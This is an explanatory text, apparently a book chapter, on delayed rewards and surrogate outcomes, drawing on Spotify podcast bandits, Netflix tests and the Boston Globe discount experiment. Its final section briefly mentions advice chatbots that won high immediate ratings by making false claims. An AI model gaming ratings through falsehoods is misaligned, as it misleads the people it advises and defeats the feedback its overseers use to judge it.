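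A lasting discovery meant at least two hours of listening spread over at least three days. The increase in total podcast listening is much smaller than the 81%, but it is better evidence of a benefit to Spotify because it accounts for any podcast listening that the new shows displaced. But it covers only podcasts, so some of the extra time could have come from music. The effect took many weeks to develop fully, so a two-week test might have badly underestimated it.

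Maystre and colleagues also applied the full formula to shows that people already knew. Recommendations often had the most effect on people who had rarely played a show or hadn't played it recently, since regular listeners would usually return anyway. This analysis used only historical data, with no live test.

### From a partial record to a belief

A new show has no listeners who discovered it 60 days ago, so the system had to give it a default stickiness. In *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) estimate the stickiness of new shows from the first days of listening. They treat recommendation as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options and observes a reward only for the option it chose. The options are new shows, and the reward is the number of days, out of the 59 after discovering a show, on which a person returns to it.

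Each person produces a record $z$ of 59 ones and zeros, one for each day, and the reward is their sum. If somebody discovered the show ten days ago, the first part of the record is complete and the rest is unknown. McDonald and colleagues assume that each show has an average record $\bar z$, which gives the share of listeners who return on each day, and that individual records vary around it:

$$\bar z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma), \qquad z = \bar z + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, V)$$

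They estimate the three parameters from past shows with complete records. The vector $\mu$ is the average over those shows, $\Sigma$ describes how shows differ from one another, and $V$ describes how listeners to the same show differ. A normal distribution describes a single string of ones and zeros poorly, but it is a reasonable description of the average of many such strings.

Suppose the first $\ell$ days of a record have arrived. With $\Sigma_{\ell\ell}$ and $V_{\ell\ell}$ for the parts of the matrices that concern those days, and $\Sigma_{\cdot\ell}$ for the covariances between all 59 days and those days, the new belief about $\bar z$ has the mean and covariance

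$$\mu' = \mu + \Sigma_{\cdot\ell}(\Sigma_{\ell\ell} + V_{\ell\ell})^{-1}(z_\ell - \mu_\ell)$$

$$\Sigma' = \Sigma - \Sigma_{\cdot\ell}(\Sigma_{\ell\ell} + V_{\ell\ell})^{-1}\Sigma_{\ell\cdot}$$

McDonald and colleagues print a plus sign in the second formula, but the standard result has a minus, since new data should reduce the uncertainty. The program repeats the update for each listener and adds up the 59 daily averages to estimate the show's stickiness.

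A simplified example with invented numbers uses only the total for the first week. Suppose people return to a typical past show on 1 day in the first week and 4 days in total. Across shows, these averages have standard deviations of 0.3 and 1.5 days and a correlation of 0.8, so each extra day in the first week predicts 0.8 × 1.5/0.3 = 4 extra days in total. A hundred people try a new show and return on an average of 1.5 days in the first week, half a day more than usual. If individual listeners' first-week totals have a standard deviation of 1.5 days, a fifth of this difference should be attributed to chance. The predicted average total therefore rises by 4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 days, from 4 to 5.6, and its standard deviation falls from 1.5 to about 1.05.

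More listeners would reduce the uncertainty only up to a point. Even with a million in the first week, the standard deviation would still be 0.9, because shows with equally good first weeks can differ later on. The remaining uncertainty shrinks only as data from later weeks arrives.

In the Spotify data, early listening was informative about a show's stickiness. McDonald and colleagues used 8.77 million records, fitting their model on 200 shows and testing it on 200 later ones. According to the fitted model, eight days of data from a very large number of listeners would explain half of the variance in stickiness between shows, and a month would explain 95%. A show's category was much less useful, because shows varied more within categories than between them.

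### Acting on the belief

Always recommending the show with the highest predicted stickiness could leave a good show undiscovered after an unlucky start. McDonald and colleagues use Thompson sampling, which draws a random value from the estimated probability distribution of each show's stickiness and recommends the show with the highest draw. A show whose stickiness is uncertain sometimes gets a high draw and gains listeners, while a clearly poor show almost never does. The random draws also spread a day's recommendations over several promising shows, which helps when the algorithm must make many choices before the next data arrive.

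Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, prove a bound on the regret of a slightly modified version. Regret here is the average shortfall per recommendation on day $t$, compared with always recommending the best show. For $N$ shows, and leaving out a small rounding term, it is at most

$$e^{-I_t}\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2N\log N}{\sigma^2/s^2 + n_t}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of individual rewards for one show, $s$ is the standard deviation of average rewards across shows, and $n_t$ is the number of listeners whose records are complete. The value of progressive feedback, $I_t$, measures how much partial records reveal about a show's average reward beyond what complete records reveal.

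In this model, $e^{-I_t}$ is the standard deviation of the belief with partial records divided by the standard deviation without them. In the example above, this ratio would be about 1.05/1.5 = 0.7 if every show had a hundred listeners. If partial records explained 95% of the variance before any record was complete, the ratio would be $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22.

During the first 60 days, $n_t$ is zero, so the bound can fall only through $I_t$. If early listening reveals nothing about the reward, the bound doesn't fall during this period, however many people receive recommendations. If it reveals the reward perfectly, the bound is the same as for a problem with no delay. Zhang and colleagues point out that the value of progressive feedback can be estimated from historical data, so a researcher could compare several early signals before using any of them. The proof assumes that the model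 fitted to past shows is correct, and Zhang and colleagues give no guarantee of when it will be.

### Waiting, a quick proxy and early records

McDonald and colleagues compared four versions of Thompson sampling in simulations that used the recorded listening. The first waits for complete records. The second uses only whether people return on the day after they discover a show. The third, the impatient bandit, uses each day's data as it arrives. The fourth is an oracle that receives all 60 days of data immediately, which is impossible in practice but shows the best result the others could achieve.

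In a simulation with 200 shows over 180 days, the version that waited chose almost blindly for the first 60 days. The next-day proxy did about as well as the impatient bandit for the first month, but then it settled on a few shows that weren't the best and stopped improving. The impatient bandit came closest to the oracle. In similar simulations, Zhang and colleagues found the proxy no better than waiting during the first 60 days, so its early advantage over waiting may depend on the set-up.

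They also replaced the model fitted to past shows with one that assumed no relationship between days. The impatient bandit then did only about as well as the version that waited. It still received every daily observation, but it could no longer use listening in the first week to predict listening in the eighth.

New shows arrive all the time, so Zhang and colleagues ran another simulation with 60 shows in which a new show replaced the oldest one each day. Over 340 days, the impatient bandit had less than half the total regret of either waiting for complete records or using the next-day proxy. Waiting was bound to do badly because each new show stayed for 60 days and its first complete records arrived just as it left.

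### A live test on new shows

Spotify then tested the belief model on hundreds of millions of people for two months. The control group received recommendations from the system of Maystre and colleagues, with its default stickiness for new shows. The treatment group received recommendations from the same system, except that Zhang and colleagues used partial records to update its predictions. The figures show the change per recommendation displayed.

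| Measure | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| First listens | almost +30% | slightly lower |
| Days of listening over 60 days | more than +50% | +7% |
| Listening time over 60 days | more than +50% | more than +10% |

Recent shows appeared about as often in both groups, so the gain came from choosing better shows and matching them to the right people. Six months later, the researchers had enough data to estimate how sticky the new shows were, and found that the treatment had shifted recommendations from the less sticky half towards the stickiest shows. But a large part of the gain for recent shows came from more people trying them, not only from stronger listening habits afterwards.

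The live system ranked shows by their average predicted stickiness, without the random draws of Thompson sampling. The test is therefore strong evidence that partial records improve predictions, but it provides little evidence about the benefit of deliberate exploration. The test also didn't include a short-term proxy, so only the simulations compare the method with one. After further tests, Spotify adopted the predictions for all users.

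### How Spotify bridged the delay

Three conditions made it possible to learn within days from an outcome that takes two months to observe. The first is that many people discover the same show at about the same time. The median show in the data had 5,800 listening records, enough to average out much of the variation between individuals.

Spotify also observes listening every day between the recommendation and the outcome. The reward is the sum of these daily observations, so the first ten days count towards the outcome and also help predict the rest. The tutor's case is harder because homework results do not add up to an exam mark. She would have to learn from earlier pupils how well homework predicts the mark, and a new kind of exercise might improve one without improving the other.

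The third condition is a supply of past shows with complete records. Each record took 60 days to complete, but Spotify could apply what it learned from them to every later show, as long as new shows resembled old ones. The test shows came out within months of the shows used to fit the model, so the simulations don't test how well the model would work after a larger change in listening habits. Spotify can still detect the model's mistakes, because every partial record is complete after 60 days.

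A tutor with a few pupils and no old records meets none of these conditions. A company that teaches thousands of pupils at once, tests them weekly and has kept the marks of earlier classes might meet all three.

Maystre and colleagues describe their goal as long-term satisfaction, but Spotify measured listening. Nobody asked participants whether they were glad they had spent the time. A person who plays a show every morning out of habit and regrets it counts the same as one who values it. Counting days also favours shows that release episodes more often. A weekly show releases only eight or nine episodes in 60 days, so a short daily news programme can easily earn a higher reward even if people value it less.

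Spotify could ask people after 60 days whether a show was worth their time and use the answers as the final outcome in the same kind of model. This would work only if daily listening predicts those answers, which none of these experiments tested.

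## Surrogate outcomes: predicting effects that take months or years

Spotify could check its podcast forecasts after sixty days, but a job-training programme may take a decade to show its full effect on earnings. Somebody has to decide whether to keep funding it long before then. Researchers often judge such actions by a surrogate outcome, an early measurement that they use to predict the late one. Cancer researchers, for example, use tumour size to predict survival. Daily listening at Spotify was part of the final outcome, but a surrogate doesn't have to be, so researchers could also use one to predict an exam mark. The prediction is based on what happened to earlier people rather than on a simulation.

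### The surrogate index

A single early measurement rarely captures everything that an action changes. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. The method needs a historical sample that contains the early measurements and the late outcome, but no record of who received the action. It also needs an experiment that records the action and the early measurements, but whose late outcome hasn't been observed yet.

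Let $M$ be a person's early measurements, $X$ the facts known about the person before the action, and $Y$ the late outcome. The surrogate index is the average late outcome of people in the historical sample with the same $M$ and $X$:

$$\mu(m,x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{hist}}[\,Y \mid M = m, X = x\,]$$

The researchers calculate this index for everyone in the experiment. If the experiment assigned the action completely at random, the predicted effect is the difference between the two groups' averages:

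$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{\text{exp}}[\,\mu(M,X) \mid A = 1\,] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{exp}}[\,\mu(M,X) \mid A = 0\,]$$

Here $A$ is 1 for people who received the action and 0 for the others.

Suppose the tutor wants to know after two weeks whether a new exercise helps. In her old records, each extra point on the second week's homework is associated with 0.5 more marks in the exam, and each extra point on a vocabulary quiz with 0.3 more. She gives the exercise to a random half of her new pupils, and it raises their homework scores by 4 points and their quiz scores by 5. The predicted effect on the exam is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.5 marks.

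The index can also reduce noise, because it leaves out the variation in marks that the early measurements don't predict. The tutor needed 800 pupils per option to detect an effect of 1 mark when marks had a variance of 100. If the early measurements predict a quarter of that variance, the index has a variance of 25, and 200 pupils per option are enough. This assumes she has enough old records that the index itself adds no error.

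### Three assumptions

Athey and colleagues prove that the effect on the index equals the effect on the late outcome under three assumptions:

- Nothing confounds the action. Apart from differences recorded in $X$, the people who received it must not differ from the others in ways that affect the results. Random assignment takes care of this.
- The early measurements carry all of the action's late effect. Among people with the same $M$ and $X$, knowing who received the action must not help to predict the outcome, or in symbols $A \perp Y \mid M, X$. This is the surrogacy assumption, which the statistician Ross Prentice formulated in 1989.
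- The relation between the early measurements and the outcome is the same in both samples. Athey and colleagues call this comparability.

The surrogacy assumption fails if the tutor's exercise gives pupils confidence that helps them in the exam but doesn't show in their homework. Similarly, smaller classes may raise adult earnings through social skills that test scores don't measure. More measurements make the assumption more plausible, but we can't test it with the two samples, because neither contains both the action and the late outcome.

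A weaker condition is enough if the goal is only to choose the best action. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) point out in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* that the index only has to get the sign of the effect right for each type of person. If the index predicts that a discount will bring in $5 from a subscriber, the firm still makes the right choice when the discount would actually bring in $20, but the wrong one when it would lose $5.

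### The surrogate paradox

Random assignment of the action doesn't rule out other causes that affect both the early measurement and the late outcome. Streaming subscribers with plenty of free time watch more and are also more likely to keep subscribing, so historical data exaggerate how much extra viewing helps retention (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023, *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*). In extreme cases, known as the surrogate paradox, an action raises an early measurement that normally goes with better outcomes, yet the action makes the late outcome worse.

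The numbers in this example are invented. Half of a service's subscribers have plenty of free time and half have little. The service tries a new home page that promotes long series.

| Subscribers | Weekly hours, old page | Weekly hours, new page | Still subscribed after a year, old page | Still subscribed after a year, new page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of free time | 20 | 23 | 90% | 90% |
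| Little free time | 4 | 3 | 50% | 45% |
| Average | 12 | 13 | 70% | 67.5% |

Under the old page, retention is 40 points higher among people who watch 16 hours more, or 2.5 points per hour. The new page adds an hour to average viewing, so the index predicts that retention will rise by 2.5 points, but it actually falls by the same amount. The people who watch more would have stayed anyway, and some others leave because they can't find anything short enough to watch.

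In this example, the page affects retention only through viewing, but surrogacy still fails. The page changes how much people with a given amount of free time watch, so the same number of hours no longer predicts the same retention. If the service had recorded free time, it could have included it in $X$ and estimated the relation between viewing and retention separately for groups with different amounts of free time.

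### Training programmes and cash grants

Researchers can test the method by hiding late outcomes they already have. Athey and colleagues did this with a job-training experiment that had followed people in four parts of California for nine years. They hid the long-term outcomes in Riverside, and in the other three places they hid who had received the training. Their estimate, based on six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, was close to the programme's measured long-term effect in Riverside. For average employment, its standard error was 35% smaller than that of the direct estimate.

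The results were less favourable across a wider range of programmes. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) used nine randomised trials from poorer countries, including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, with outcomes 5 to 20 years later. The index underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, regardless of the statistical method used to build it. If the tutor's marks have a standard deviation of 10, that is half a mark, or half the effect of her diagnostic test. With the method developed in the paper, the index's estimates were biased but less noisy, with standard errors about half the size of those from the real outcomes.

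Bernard and colleagues suspect that the early surveys missed some of the ways the programmes helped. They suggest treating the estimates as a reasonable lower bound, but estimates that are too low on average can still be too high in a particular case, and in the streaming example the error went in the opposite direction. Bernard and colleagues also found no sign that the bias depended on how accurately the index predicted outcomes in the historical data, so a good fit there gives little reassurance that the bias is small.

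### Two hundred tests at Netflix

Online firms can check an index against many more experiments. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined tests of 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. Their index used linear regression to predict the late outcome, a measure of user behaviour averaged over 63 days, from the same measure on each of the first 14 days. They call this approach an auto-surrogate.

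They assumed that Netflix would launch a version if it had a statistically significant positive effect, and compared the launch decisions at 14 days with those at 63 days.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Same decision at 14 and 63 days | about 95% |
| Launches at 14 days that the 63-day result confirmed | 79% |
| Launches at 63 days that the index also found | 65% |
| Launches at 14 days of a version with a significant negative effect at 63 days | none |

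The 95% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that never launched anything would have agreed about 90% of the time. The three rates together imply that only about one version in ten deserved a launch at 63 days, and that the index would have missed about 37 of 105 good versions and launched about 18 that the longer test didn't confirm. Some of those 18 may still have helped, since a real effect can fall short of statistical significance.

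Faster testing may be worth missing a third of the good versions. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need to run about 53% more two-week tests than two-month tests to gain as much, while the shorter cycle could allow up to four times as many. The calculation assumes that further tests cost little and that good ideas don't run out.

The task was also fairly easy, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average and the index predicts a measure from that measure's own recent values. Two months is short compared with the time some effects take to develop.

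### Discounts at the Boston Globe

Yang and colleagues used an index to choose actions as well as evaluate them. The Boston Globe wanted to know which digital subscribers to offer a discount to keep them from cancelling. In August 2018, it lowered the price for 806 of about 45,000 subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. The newspaper assigned the discounts at random, with higher probabilities for people who seemed likely to cancel.

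Early revenue is a poor guide to the discount's long-term effect. Giving the discount to a subscriber who would have stayed anyway immediately costs the newspaper 8 × $1.94 = $15.52, whereas the revenue from subscribers who stay because of the discount arrives over months or years. The index therefore combined revenue over the first six months with the number of articles each person read in 20 sections of the website.

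After 18 months, the researchers could compare policies learned from different data by the revenue that subscribers had actually brought in.

| Data used to learn the policy | Result, measured by 18-month revenue |
|---|---|
| Revenue over the first one to six months | No detectable gain over giving no discounts |
| Index from the first month | No detectable gain over giving no discounts |
| Index from the first two to six months | A significant gain over giving no discounts |
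| Realised 18-month revenue | $8 more per subscriber than the six-month index, with a 95% interval from $5 less to $24 more |

The first month was probably too short because the discount was still running, so nobody had yet reacted to the return of the full price.

The policy based on the index may thus be about as good as one that required another year of waiting, but the test could have missed a substantial difference. Yang and colleagues evaluated the policies on a fifth of the subscribers, who would include only about 160 of those with a discount. The two policies also treated 72% of people identically, so fewer cases could show a difference between them. The advantage over the policy based on short-term revenue is uncertain too, since the table compares each policy only with giving no discounts.

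The researchers estimated that their approach was worth $4–5 million over three years, across this experiment and a second one with about 95,000 subscribers. The figure is future revenue projected by the index itself, not money the newspaper had collected.

### Where firms trust early results

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants broadly agreed that early and late effects usually have the same sign. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early effect on the same measure that the firm cares about in the long run.

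The size of an effect is less stable. At Pinterest, the effect of notification badges on daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. In an advertising experiment on the music service Pandora, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

Reversals of sign are most common when a firm changes how it treats the quality of content, squeezes more money out of players of a game, or tests certain kinds of pricing. Sigerson and colleagues collected several examples from earlier reports:

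| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications | People spent less time on Facebook | After a year, they spent more time than people without the change |
| Facebook ranked posts with fewer quality terms, such as those against clickbait | After a month, people saw about 0.4% more posts and other items | After two years, they were less active |
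| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time was down 0.5% | After three months, watch time was higher than in the comparison group |
| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | People put more effort into refining their searches | They gradually came back less often |

A plausible explanation for all these examples is that low-quality content holds people's attention at first, or makes them work harder to find what they want, but they later lose interest in the service. A firm that judged these changes by activity alone after a few weeks would have made the wrong choice.

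Sigerson and colleagues concede that the evidence that reversals are rare is not systematic. Firms usually stop a test early if its effect is very good or very bad, so the tests that run for a year are not typical. Participants were also sceptical of early measures for new products, radical redesigns and rare purchases such as holidays.

Many of them doubted the assumptions behind indices fitted to historical data. One problem is that such an index can look more precise than it is. If early measurements predicted only 1% of the variance in the tutor's marks, the earlier formula would give a sample size of just 8 pupils per option, but the exercise is unlikely to affect the mark only through measurements so weakly related to it.

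Permanent changes violate surrogacy in another way. A new ranking algorithm keeps affecting people after the first two weeks, so measurements from those weeks can't capture its whole effect. The same is true of any policy that a learner keeps using.

### Correcting for causes nobody recorded

A service can't include subscribers' free time in the index if it never recorded it. Bibaut and colleagues instead use past experiments that randomly assigned people to different versions, so free time can't explain, except by chance, why one group watched more than another. They can then check whether the versions that raised viewing also raised retention.

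Most versions have tiny effects, so chance differences between groups can still distort the results. A group that happens to include more people with free time will show both higher viewing and higher retention, which brings back the false relation. Bibaut and colleagues remove this bias by splitting each group at random and measuring viewing in one part and retention in the other. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) extends the idea to relations that aren't straight lines. The original method also assumes, roughly, that extra viewing has the same effect on different kinds of people, which isn't true of the two groups in the example above, and it needs many long experiments, which most firms don't have.

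*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) instead uses two indirect signs of the missing cause. Suppose a pupil's mark equals her homework score plus 10 times her motivation. The tutor can't observe motivation, but has a questionnaire answer $W$, which equals motivation plus random error. If the tutor predicts marks from homework and $W$ by ordinary regression, the error in $W$ makes its coefficient too small. The homework coefficient then includes part of motivation's effect, because motivated pupils also do better homework.

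The second sign, $Z$, corrects this. It might be whether the pupil came to an optional open evening, which reflects motivation but has no effect of its own on the mark. The tutor looks for a function $h$ whose errors average zero in the historical data whatever the value of $Z$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid Z, M, X\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,h(W, M, X) \mid Z, M, X\,]$$

If the coefficient on $W$ were too small, the formula would underpredict the marks of the motivated pupils who came to the open evening. Only the correct coefficients, 1 for homework and 10 for $W$, remove that pattern. The tutor then uses $h$ in place of the ordinary index.

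Hung and Chen tested this on Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people. They randomly split the data from a randomised trial into two halves, hid the late outcome in one and the treatment in the other, and predicted the fourth-year outcome from data for the second and third years. Their $W$ was whether a person had a high-school equivalency certificate, and their $Z$ was whether English was the person's mother tongue.

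| Method | Effect on weekly earnings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The trial's own late outcomes | $15.30 | $5.49 |
| Ordinary surrogate index | $7.05 | $3.70 |
| Ordinary index with $W$ and $Z$ as extra predictors | $7.30 | $3.69 |
| Proximal surrogate index | $16.43 | $7.92 |

The new estimate is much closer to the trial's, and the results for employment show the same pattern. But the new estimate's standard error is more than twice that of the ordinary index, so the close match may be partly luck. The choice of signs is also debatable, because the method requires that a certificate only reflect the hidden cause, and a certificate may itself help people find work.

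Hung and Chen must still assume that the action affects the final outcome only through the early measurements. Their method would handle a pupil's unrecorded motivation, but not an exercise that builds pupils' confidence if that confidence shows only in the exam.

### When a learner optimises the prediction

An analyst uses an index to judge a handful of proposals, but a learner rewarded with the index searches for the highest-scoring action, so it favours actions whose effects the index overestimates.

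Suppose the tutor tries 100 exercises whose true effects on the mark have a standard deviation of 1. The index adds an error to each, also with a standard deviation of 1, because some exercises improve homework more than they improve the mark. If the effects and errors are normally distributed and independent, the exercise with the highest predicted effect will have an average predicted effect of 3.5 marks and an average true effect of 1.8. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, these averages will be 7.9 and 0.8. Testing each exercise on more pupils wouldn't reduce these errors, because they don't come from small samples.

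The tutor still gains something in both cases, but she could lose if the search leads to actions unlike any in her records. In those records, the pupils who did well on homework were the ones who had understood the lesson, but a learning algorithm rewarded for homework scores could raise them by setting easier homework. Yang and colleagues describe a similar risk for newspapers. If only devoted subscribers read a certain section, the index will be higher for people who read it, and an action that pushes others to read it will raise the index without making them more loyal.

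A participant in the industry workshop gave another example. A firm finds that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60, and starts sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer indicates that people are interested in the service.

Two examples come close to a measured case. In Facebook's experiment with fewer quality terms, activity rose after a month but was lower after two years. The advice chatbots got high immediate ratings with false claims. However, neither example involved a learner optimising an index fitted to late outcomes, because Facebook's staff chose to remove the quality terms and the chatbots optimised raw ratings.

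Such a learner needs late outcomes from its own new actions, because it can't learn from old records how the relation has changed. In the second experiment at the Boston Globe, the researchers kept some randomness in who received offers so they could continue learning. They found some evidence that the relation between subscribers' characteristics and outcomes had shifted since the first experiment, and based the next policy on the newer data alone.

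This check takes as long as the outcome takes to arrive, and the learner may revise its policy many times in the meantime. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that even a few long experiments are valuable for this check, and that nobody can validate an index without any. A firm could keep a random group of users on the old policy until the late outcomes arrive, then compare the predicted gain with the real one. But this comparison would measure the combined effect of all the revisions and wouldn't show which of them had gone wrong.
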